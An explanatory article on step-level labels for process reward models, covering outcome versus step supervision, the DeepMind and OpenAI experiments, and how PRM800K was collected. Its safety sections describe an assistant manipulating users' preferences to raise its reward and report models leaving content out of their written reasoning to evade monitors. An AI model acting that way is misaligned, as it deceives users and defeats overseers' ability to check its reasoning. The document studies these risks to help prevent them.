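# Collecting step-level correctness labels for reasoning and process reward models

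## What step-level labels are and how reward models use them

Language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out their working and then giving an answer. A step-level correctness label is a judgement of whether one step of that working is correct. Researchers collect these labels mainly to train process reward models, which score a solution one step at a time. A developer can use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

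Take a small problem. A baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls, sells 9 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does the baker fill? One model-written solution, call it A, might run:

1. 4 × 6 = 24, so the baker makes 24 rolls.
2. 24 − 9 = 15, so 15 rolls remain.
3. 15 ÷ 3 = 5, so the baker fills 5 bags.

Solution B goes wrong in the middle:

1. 4 × 6 = 24, so the baker makes 24 rolls.
2. 24 + 9 = 33, so 33 rolls remain.
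3. 33 ÷ 3 = 11, so the baker fills 11 bags.

Each numbered line is a step, and the number of bags in the last line is the final answer. A prefix is the problem plus the solution up to and including a given step. Real solutions rarely come numbered, so researchers usually split them into steps at line breaks.

Much of the research uses two problem sets, GSM8K and MATH. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 competition problems whose boxed final answers a program can check. Both are now too easy to separate the best models. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a "saturated legacy benchmark",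 and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) puts the top models between 98.2 and 99.2 on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Accuracy figures from 2021 to 2024 therefore describe much weaker systems than today's.

### Outcome labels, step labels and the models they train

An outcome label is a single judgement on a whole solution, usually based on whether its final answer matches the reference answer. Solution A is labelled "correct" and solution B "incorrect", and no person has to read either one. A step-level label is a judgement on one step. All three steps of A are correct. In B, the first step is correct and the second is incorrect, while the third is harder to label, for reasons explained below. Some schemes allow a middle value. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) let human graders mark a step as neutral when its status was ambiguous, for instance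 when it was technically valid but a poor suggestion.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from outcome labels to score a whole solution. Cobbe and colleagues trained an early ORM, which they called a verifier. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step-level labels to score each step.

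An ORM and a PRM can be almost the same model. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), both reward models predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step, and only the training target differed. The ORM's target after each step was whether the full solution went on to reach the reference answer, while the PRM's was whether the steps so far were right. Step 1 of solution B correctly calculates 4 × 6 as 24, so the PRM's target there is "correct", but the ORM's is "incorrect" because the solution ends in a wrong answer. An ORM has to learn where solutions tend to go wrong from many such examples. Lightman and colleagues call this the credit-assignment problem, and they attribute their PRM's strong performance to step labels making it easier.

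Training a PRM means penalizing it for each step on which its prediction misses the label. Let $r_i$ be the PRM's probability that step $i$ is correct, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the label is "correct" and 0 if it is "incorrect". The penalty for one step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the PRM gave to the actual label, and the loss for a solution adds up the penalties over its $K$ labeled steps:

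$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\right]$$

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives this per-step cross-entropy loss for PRMs, but prints it without the leading minus sign. The ORM loss has the same form, with one term for the whole solution. Suppose a PRM gives the first two steps of solution B probabilities of 0.98 and 0.10. The labels are 1 and 0, so the loss with natural logarithms is −log 0.98 − log 0.90, or about 0.13. A confident mistake raises the loss sharply. If the PRM had given the bad second step 0.90 instead, the loss would be about 2.32.

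Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict three classes (positive, neutral and negative). Wang and colleagues found little difference between using two classes and three, and used two. Some newer reward models output their verdicts as text. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes one PRM that outputs "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and another that first writes a rationale for each verdict.

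### From step scores to a chosen solution

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues use the lowest score instead. The table applies both rules to invented scores for A, B and two other three-step solutions to the baker's problem.

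| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.98, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.99, 0.70, 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The product and the minimum both rank A first and B last, but they rank C and D in opposite orders. The product gives a lower score to the solution with three slightly doubtful steps than to the one with a single more doubtful step, and the minimum does the reverse. The product also penalizes long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60 and three such steps have a product of 0.86, while the minimum is 0.95 in both cases.

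The choice between the product and the minimum may matter little in practice. When Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, they got a right answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, counting neutral steps as correct. Both rules remain in use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) evaluates PRMs trained as yes-or-no classifiers with the product and PRMs that output other kinds of score with the minimum.

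Neither the product nor the minimum of the step scores makes sense if each score is an estimate of the chance of eventually reaching the right answer from a given prefix. Some researchers use "PRM" for a model that produces such estimates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the step reward this way, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes this usage and distinguishes it from step correctness proper. The estimate after step 3 already takes steps 1 and 2 into account, so multiplying all three counts the same doubts repeatedly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, recommend using only the last score for such models. In their tests, the last score did better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on labels that estimate this chance, but worse for PRMs trained on labels from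 people or from a language model acting as judge.

In best-of-N, a developer samples N solutions to the same problem, gives each a single score with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-4 on the table above keeps solution A. Researchers also use best-of-N to test reward models, by reporting the share of chosen solutions whose final answers are right. A larger N raises the chance of finding a good solution, but also of finding a bad one that happens to score well. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then started to fall, and they attributed this to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

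Majority voting needs no reward model. The developer samples N solutions and takes the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed the method and called it self-consistency. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that many different routes lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. On GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues measured a 77.7% error rate for single samples from a model prompted with five examples, and 41.5% with majority voting over 96 samples.

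Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is the most common one. Suppose five sampled solutions to the baker's problem give the answers 11, 11, 11, 5 and 5, and the correct answer is 5. Voting returns 11. If the reward model scores the three wrong solutions 0.03 each and the two right ones 0.90 and 0.51, best-of-5 returns 5. A hybrid method, weighted voting, adds up the scores behind each answer and also returns 5, which totals 1.41 against 0.09 for 11. Uesato and colleagues found that weighted voting lowered final-answer error by about one percentage point compared with keeping the top-scoring solution, but Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain with their PRM. Majority voting is the usual baseline for reward models because it is easy to run and fairly strong.

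### Why labeling often stops at the first error

Step 3 of solution B correctly divides 33 by 3 to get 11, but there were never 33 rolls, and the step leads to a wrong answer. Two careful graders could disagree about whether the step is correct without either misreading it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models locate errors, gives a similar case in which a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. A grader who judges each line on its own terms would pass the later steps, while one who asks whether each line belongs in a sound solution would fail them.

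First-error labeling avoids the question because the grader marks only the earliest wrong step, and all steps before it count as correct. The whole record for solution B is "first error at step 2".

Projects differ in how they treat the steps after the first error. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. They labeled that step and every later one incorrect, which is consistent with their labels recording whether the steps so far are correct. Lightman and colleagues gave the PRM no labels beyond the first error, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a dataset that drops the later steps.

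Lightman and colleagues also had a practical reason for first-error labeling, which was to compare PRMs and ORMs cleanly. For a fully correct solution, step-level and outcome labels carry the same information, and for a flawed one, first-error labeling adds only the location of the first mistake. In principle it also adds little work, because a grader without an answer key must look for a mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is right, and can stop on finding one.

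Other projects also label the later steps, which requires extra rules. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the reasoning, but as correct if it only restates the current state of the solution. Step 3 of solution B would be wrong under that rule. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) deals with models that go back and repair their own work. Its rules label such a repair as correct and any step that keeps building on the mistake as incorrect. Solution B, for example, might continue, "Wait, the baker sold those 9 rolls, so 24 − 9 = 15, which makes 5 bags." First-error labeling stops at step 2 and would miss this repair, which matters more for models that write long solutions and often revisit earlier steps.

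### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Outcome labels do not locate mistakes, and they miss flawed solutions that reach the correct final answer. A wrong step in such a solution is called a trace error.

Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model they had trained only on whether its final answers were right. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every 2 days. The model first correctly computes 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. In its next step, it writes that Tyrion goes out "6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12. Because 12 is the right answer, the outcome label is "correct", and training on outcomes rewards the nonsensical statements along with the arithmetic. A step-level label would mark the second step as wrong.

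That example was chosen for being bad, but trace errors were not rare. When this kind of model answered correctly, 19.8% of its solutions still contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. Their final-answer error rates were 23.5% and 22.3%, so a test of final answers would have shown little difference between them.

Solutions with correct final answers contain wrong steps more often when the problems are harder. Zheng and colleagues had experts check such solutions from a range of open 2024 models and found a wrong step in 3.5% of them on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. Newer models may well have lower rates, but answer checking is still a weak test of reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes this criticism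 of current mathematics benchmarks that look only at the final answer.

### Four views on where step labels should come from

A program can produce an outcome label wherever a reference answer exists, but no equally simple check exists for a single step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for PRMs. Researchers have taken four positions on it:

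- People should grade the steps, as they did for PRM800K, the set of about 800,000 labels that Lightman and colleagues released.
- Developers should compute the labels from rollouts, which means sampling continuations from each prefix and checking whether they reach the reference answer, as Wang and colleagues did.
- A language model should act as the judge and mark which steps are correct, an approach that Zhang and colleagues compared with the use of people and rollouts.
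- Developers should skip step annotation and use outcomes alone, either by rewarding final answers directly, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning model R1, or by deriving step scores from outcome labels, as in a method called PRIME.

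## The case for having people grade each step

Supporters of human grading argue that step labels show where a solution went wrong, so the reward model does not have to infer it. They also argue that step labels reward reasoning that people endorse, while outcome labels reward any reasoning that reaches the right answer.

Most of the direct evidence comes from two experiments, one at DeepMind in 2022 and one at OpenAI in 2023. The models are outdated, but the experiments are still useful for comparing kinds of label because each team built its reward models from one base model and varied the supervision.

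### Why it helps to know where a solution failed

Lightman and colleagues argue that credit assignment is hardest for an ORM on difficult problems, because most sampled solutions there contain an error somewhere and one more "incorrect" label adds little information.

Suppose 95% of solutions to a problem fail. Learning that a particular one failed then gives −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits of information. If that solution has ten steps, each equally likely to hold the first error, learning which step it is gives another log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

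A step label also credits the correct steps before the error. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Save the Good Prefix* that reinforcement learning on outcomes fails to credit correct steps in a partly successful solution. They add that PRM scores are often noisy, so a precise label does not guarantee a precise reward.

If the argument is right, PRMs should choose better solutions than ORMs, above all on hard problems. DeepMind's experiment used easy ones.

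### Similar answers but sounder reasoning on GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues trained GSM8K solvers in two main ways, both starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model. One solver imitated the dataset's human-written solutions. The other was given only five worked examples. It sampled 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process-based, because people supplied every step, and the second method as outcome-based.

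They then added an outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM), and trained the PRM on human labels for 1,560 solutions. Each reward model could choose among 96 solutions at test time or supply the reward for further training. Human raters checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each model for errors in the reasoning trace. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Training of the solver | Model choosing the solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
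| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| ORM scores as reward, no imitation | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then final answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Imitation, then ORM scores as reward | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then PRM scores as reward | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Final-answer error was similar for the two approaches, at 16.6% for the solver trained on final answers alone and 14.8% for the imitator when an ORM chose the solutions. Trace error differed much more. Uesato and colleagues report a best result of 12.4% for training directly on final answers and 3.8% for process-based methods. They conclude that sound reasoning requires process-based feedback or a reward model that emulates it.

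The results include an exception. A solver that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers reached 3.7% trace error when an ORM chose among its solutions. The 12.4% came from a solver that had almost no human-written reasoning to learn from, so the contrast reflects imitation more than grading. The fairest test of grading is to pair the imitation solver with each reward model in turn. There the PRM cut trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%, or about two solutions in 200. That difference is well within the noise, because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if two raters had to flag a mistake, and 22.8% if one were enough.

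Although the ORM was trained to predict outcome labels, its predictions on steps that people had graded matched the step labels more often, 85% of the time compared with 77% for the outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. They suspect that recognizing a correct step is simpler for a model than working out the final answer internally and checking against it. In solution B, "4 × 6 = 24" is correct and shows no sign of the later mistake, so an ORM that evaluates only that line will mark it correct, contrary to the outcome label it was trained to predict.

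This helps explain why ORM scores made a better reward than final answers did. Using ORM scores as the reward lowered trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any imitation or step grading. So for grade-school mathematics, outcome labels can supply much of what human graders would.

Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing from that. They argue that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so checking answers indirectly checks steps. In other settings, bad behavior can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting more satisfaction. The high rates of trace errors on olympiad-level problems suggest that even within mathematics, a correct answer is weaker evidence of correct steps when the problem is hard.

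The experiments also used reward models to decide when to give no answer. When the imitation solver with the PRM skipped the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Skipping reduced error about fivefold for imitation solvers with either reward model, and about threefold for the solver trained on final answers alone. Uesato and colleagues suggest that reward models can estimate their confidence better when the steps are sound, but say this needs more study.

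### A clearer advantage on MATH

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger base model (GPT-4) and far more grading than Uesato and colleagues, with about 800,000 step labels compared with 9,856. They kept the solver fixed and compared only how well the reward models chose among its solutions. Each reward model chose from 1,860 solutions per problem on MATH, and from 100 per question on recent US Advanced Placement (AP) school exams and AMC mathematics contests. Their figures are percentages of problems solved.

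| Test | Problems | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 500 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All exams | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

On MATH, the PRM's lead over the ORM was 29 problems out of 500. If anything, the test favored the ORM, because it counted only final answers, which the ORM had learned to predict. The lead also grew with the number of solutions to choose from, which suggests that the PRM was less likely to pick a convincing wrong solution. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions grew, while the PRM's did not.

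The exams came out after OpenAI had assembled GPT-4's pretraining data, so the solver could not have memorized them. The PRM came first on all four, and the ORM fell below majority voting on all three AP tests. These are small samples, though. The PRM's lead over majority voting in calculus amounts to three questions. (The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but its counts for the separate exams add up to 234.)

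Lightman and colleagues also broke the MATH results down by difficulty and found a gap at every level, though the credit-assignment argument would lead one to expect the largest gap on the hardest problems.

### Separating the type of label from everything else

The main comparison cannot show that step labels caused the difference, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The PRM's training set consisted mostly of wrong-answer solutions, which the researchers picked because an earlier PRM scored them highly. The ORM was trained on an unselected sample about ten times as large. Lightman and colleagues could not train the ORM on the PRM's set alone because it contained too few right answers. They tried mixing those solutions with unselected ones, but this did not improve the ORM.

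A second problem is that final-answer checking rewards lucky answers, which may have damaged the ORM. One can blame this on outcome labels themselves or on this way of checking them, and the distinction matters for tasks where lucky answers are rare.

Repeating the comparison with human graders would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues let their large PRM stand in for them. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a much smaller model, then labeled the same solutions in three ways:

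- Step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error.
- Outcome labels from the large PRM, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed.
- Outcome labels from checking the final answer.

Final-answer checking labels the face-mask solution "correct" despite its nonsensical second step. If the large PRM detects the bad step, its outcome label for the solution is "incorrect", and its step labels are "correct" for the first step and "incorrect" for the second. Any gap in results between the two kinds of outcome label reflects lucky answers, and any gap between the large PRM's outcome and step labels reflects the value of knowing where the error is.

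Small reward models trained on step labels were the best at picking correct solutions from 500 per problem, at every training set size. Models trained on outcome labels from the large PRM came second, and those trained on final-answer checking came third. Because all three used the same training solutions, neither the selection of training data nor correct answers reached through faulty reasoning can explain the advantage of step labels over the PRM's outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues consider the comparison between those two more relevant, but accept that readers may prefer final-answer checking as the baseline.

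The drawback of this fix is that the labels came from the large PRM, which makes mistakes of its own. It tended to rate steps as correct, so the researchers counted a step as wrong whenever the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The result is good evidence for labeling steps but much weaker evidence that people must do the labeling. People graded the data used to train the large PRM, but that model then labeled steps well enough to train other models, which supports using models as judges.

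Lightman and colleagues suggest that DeepMind saw so little difference between step and outcome supervision because it used too little step supervision. In their controlled experiment, a little step supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and step supervision did better than outcome supervision as the amount of both grew. The DeepMind numbers fit this explanation. Uesato's PRM learned from 1,560 graded solutions, while the ORM would have had roughly 680,000, from 96 samples for each of some 7,100 training problems.

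That explanation is plausible but untested on GSM8K, since neither team returned to that dataset with more step labels. Uesato's PRM also started from the trained ORM, so it had been trained on outcome labels before any human grades.

### The safety argument

The other argument for grading steps is about safety. A model rewarded only for results may find ways to get them that its developers never wanted. Lightman and colleagues argue that step rewards are safer because they directly reinforce reasoning that people have approved, and that such reasoning should also be easier to interpret.

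Uesato and colleagues describe one version of the danger, which safety researchers call tampering. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction could raise its reward by nudging the user toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action separately, a later change in preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't reward the assistant for causing that change. A developer could keep outcome rewards and penalize tampering, but this works only for tampering that someone can detect.

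Grading actions also has a weakness, because the grader has to understand them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a developer can reward a layout for low power use and small area without knowing why it works, but needs detailed expertise to judge each design decision. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere. They also list the tampering argument among the motivations that no one had yet tested, and it could not be tested on GSM8K.

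Safer methods often sacrifice some performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, and competition gives developers a reason to avoid such methods. Lightman and colleagues say that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", since their PRM also performed better. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualifies the claim with "at least in the math domain".

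A LessWrong post with the same title as the announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objects that the experiments measure capability and relate to safety only by analogy. The objection is fair, because the safety argument is about training the solver. Lightman and colleagues showed that a PRM picks better solutions from a fixed solver, but they never used one to train the solver. Uesato and colleagues did train solvers on reward-model scores, and the final-answer error was 12.9% with the PRM and 12.7% with the ORM. This suggests that choosing the PRM sacrifices almost no accuracy on grade-school problems.

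### Whether the written steps are the real reasoning

Graders see only the steps a model writes, and Uesato and colleagues caution that these steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. They consider this caveat especially important where a model might deceive.

A model's written steps may not reflect how it reasoned. This matters little when PRMs are used to choose solutions, because a correct derivation is useful to a student however the model arrived at it. But it weakens the safety argument, which assumes that a model trained to write approved steps also learns to reason in an approved way, when it might learn only to write them.

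Evidence from late 2026 makes the worry more pressing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

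A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, likewise found that the length of task models can do without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. A grade-school problem takes a strong student far less than 40 minutes, so a current model may not need the steps it writes on problems like those in GSM8K, and labels on those steps may reveal little about how it got the answer.

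According to 凤凰网, recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the two trends to different parts of development. Better base models do more reasoning without writing it down, while reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes.

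Step rewards might add to the problem, because they shape the written reasoning that people want to use as evidence. Neither Uesato's nor Lightman's experiments tested for this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls the ability to monitor written reasoning potentially fragile and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Rewarding a model for steps that graders like is one such decision.

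Written reasoning still carries a good deal of information about how a model reasons. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning showed. AISI also considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that takes long reasoning to carry out. By the same logic, step labels should reveal most about a model's actual reasoning on problems too long for it to solve without writing out its reasoning.

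## How PRM800K was collected and what it contains

Most of the evidence for human step labels on competition mathematics comes from PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected. They took problems from MATH and generated all the solutions with one model, a version of GPT-4 that they had fine-tuned to put each step on its own line. Their paper credits a team at Scale, a data-labeling company, and many individual graders for the grading. In a July 2023 talk hosted by OpenAI, Hunter Lightman said that figuring out how to recruit graders took a lot of time. The team ended up with mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job at slightly better pay.

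PRM800K was collected in two phases. One released record from phase 1 is dated July 2022 and one from phase 2 is dated January 2023, so collection lasted at least six months.

### Phase 1: rating several candidates for each step

In phase 1, the model proposed one or more candidates for the next step, and the grader rated each one positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Roughly, a positive step is correct and makes progress, a neutral step is correct but makes none, and a negative step is wrong or unreasonable. The solution then continued from a randomly selected positive candidate, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. If every candidate was negative, the grader could write a step instead.

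*Excerpt from OpenAI's PRM800K process supervision dataset* (Birch-san, 2023) reproduces a record from the release that shows what grading was like. The problem asks how many two-digit numbers are 2 more than a multiple of 8, and the answer is 12. The finished solution has 11 steps, but the grader had to give 35 ratings because the model proposed seven candidate steps each at four points. Many were near-duplicates. At step 8, three of the seven were the same sentence, "Let's try n=3." The grader chose none of the seven and instead wrote a step proposing to keep trying numbers until one had three digits. Only one of the seven had a negative rating, so the interface evidently let graders write steps more freely than the paper describes.

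Lightman and colleagues found this procedure cumbersome. The candidates were often repetitive, and graders spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. Some solutions had long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress. In others, the model kept proposing bad steps and needed constant supervision. Phase 1 produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset, before the team changed its method.

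### Phase 2: grading finished solutions up to the first error

In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance. Graders labeled the steps in order and stopped at the first one they rated negative, so they no longer had to steer the model or read past a mistake.

The work ran in ten rounds, which the paper calls generations. In each round, the researchers sampled many solutions to each problem, ranked them with the current PRM, and sent graders the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. They then retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far. The graders also saw some correct solutions. The researchers inserted a few deliberately, and others got through because the program that checked final answers sometimes rejected a right one.

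### What graders saw and how the researchers checked them

A screenshot in the paper shows the interface on an easy algebra problem. The problem is at the top, with its correct answer in brackets. The solution's steps are listed below it, each with the three rating options beside it.

Lightman and colleagues gave graders the correct final answer because it could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing them toward one way of solving the problem. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, showed their annotators the reference solution from GSM8K. Zheng and colleagues also provided reference solutions for ProcessBench, after annotators with doctoral-level training reported hesitating when they were unsure how to solve a problem.

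Most phase 2 solutions ended in a wrong answer, so graders who were shown the correct answer could usually tell before reading the first step that there was a mistake somewhere. That probably made them search harder, but it may also have led some to mark a doubtful step as the error when the real one came later.

Graders had three ways out of a difficult case:

- They could flag a step that they did not know how to label, though they rarely did.
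- They could report the problem itself as broken.
- They could give up on a solution that was taking too long, or when the instructions were unclear.

To check the graders, the researchers created gold labels marking which steps in certain solutions could reasonably be called incorrect. To join phase 2, each grader had to label 30 of these solutions and agree with the gold labels at least 75% of the time. If the researchers counted agreement by solution, a grader could miss seven of the 30 and still pass.

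The checks continued during labeling. In each generation, the researchers set aside 10 to 20 problems as further quality-control questions and mixed them at random into the ordinary tasks. They removed graders whose quality fell too far and used common mistakes to write training material for the remaining graders. The paper describes these checks only for phase 2.

Uesato and colleagues instead had two people label the same solution in 20% of cases. They dropped problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous and the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, which together removed about 20% of their data. Double labeling measures how consistent graders are with one another, whereas gold labels measure how well graders match the researchers, so gold labels are only as reliable as the researchers' own reading of the mathematics.

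### One record from start to finish

OpenAI released the raw records and added explanatory comments to one of them. Each record identifies the grader by an anonymous code and gives the date, the generation, and whether the solution was a quality-control question. It also contains the problem, its reference solution and answer, the model's full solution, the PRM's score, every rating, and the reason the grading ended.

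The problem in the commented record asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, where 20! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. Factoring both numbers into primes shows that 200,000 = 2⁶ × 5⁵ and that 20! contains 2¹⁸ and 5⁴, so the greatest common factor is 2⁶ × 5⁴, or 40,000. The model wrote 16 steps and arrived at 320,000, which cannot be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger.

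The mistake is in step 3, where the model wrote 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴. That product is actually 320,000. The grader gave seven ratings:

| Step | Content | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Restatement of the task | 0 |
| 2 | Proposal to factor both numbers into primes | 0 |
| 3, as written | 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | −1 |
| 3, alternative | A factorial is a multiple of every number up to its input | 0 |
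| 3, alternative | A factor tree that gives the same wrong result, 2⁹ × 5⁴ | −1 |
| 3, alternative | Proposal to use a factor tree on 200,000 | 0 |
| 3, alternative | A factorial is divisible by every prime up to its input | 0 |

OpenAI commented that step 1 is neutral because it is not incorrect but makes no progress. The neutral rating for step 2 is more surprising, because factoring both numbers is what the reference solution does. But in Birch-san's record, a proposal to just plug in numbers and see what happens was rated positive. Graders seem to have drawn the line between neutral and positive in different places.

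As the last four rows show, grading did not always stop as soon as a phase 2 grader found a mistake. The interface could offer alternatives to that step, and the grader rated those too. Grading then ended, with "found_error" as the recorded reason. The other possible reasons are that the solution reached the correct answer, the grader reported a broken problem, or the grader gave up. The ratings of alternatives give the PRM acceptable and unacceptable steps that follow the same prefix.

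The remaining 13 steps have no labels. Ten of them correctly factor 20!, and only the last two use the wrong factorization of 200,000. Most of the work after the first error was therefore sound, but the ratings don't show this.

The PRM gave this solution a score of 0.011, or about a 1% chance that every step was correct. Phase 2 was supposed to show graders wrong solutions that the PRM rated highly. Perhaps this one was selected despite its low score because the other wrong solutions to the problem scored even lower.

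### The size and balance of the dataset

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Before training, they removed labels on quality-control questions and labels from tasks that a grader could not complete. That left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The public release is unfiltered, so anyone who trains on all of it uses over a third more labels than OpenAI did, including those from the uncompleted tasks.

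The two phases produced very different data:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions ending in a correct answer | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Steps labeled correct | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Phase 1 has a much higher share of correct solutions than phase 2 but a lower share of correct steps, because the two phases used different procedures. In phase 1, a solution continued only from steps that the grader had accepted or written, so it usually reached the right answer, but the rejected candidates along the way added many negative labels. In phase 2, a solution usually ended in a wrong answer, but every step before its first error counts as correct.

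Labeling was especially labor-intensive in phase 1. The overall share of correct solutions is 14.2%, which implies that phase 1 supplied only about 1.4% of the solutions. It supplied 5% of the labels, so a phase 1 solution had roughly three and a half times as many labels as the average solution.

None of these percentages measures how good GPT-4 was at mathematics. The 13.2% is low because the researchers went looking for wrong answers.

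### Why only 500 test problems remain

MATH originally had 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. As the project grew, Lightman and colleagues were collecting labels on several solutions to the same training problem, and they worried that the PRM would overfit by learning the particular problems instead of how to judge reasoning. They therefore moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and tested only on the other 500, which they chose at random. They showed that the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in these 500 was close to that of the full test set. Many developers still report results on this smaller set, known as MATH-500.

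A smaller test set gives noisier results. For a true accuracy of about 78%, the 95% margin of error is around 3.6 percentage points with 500 problems and 1.1 points with 5,000.

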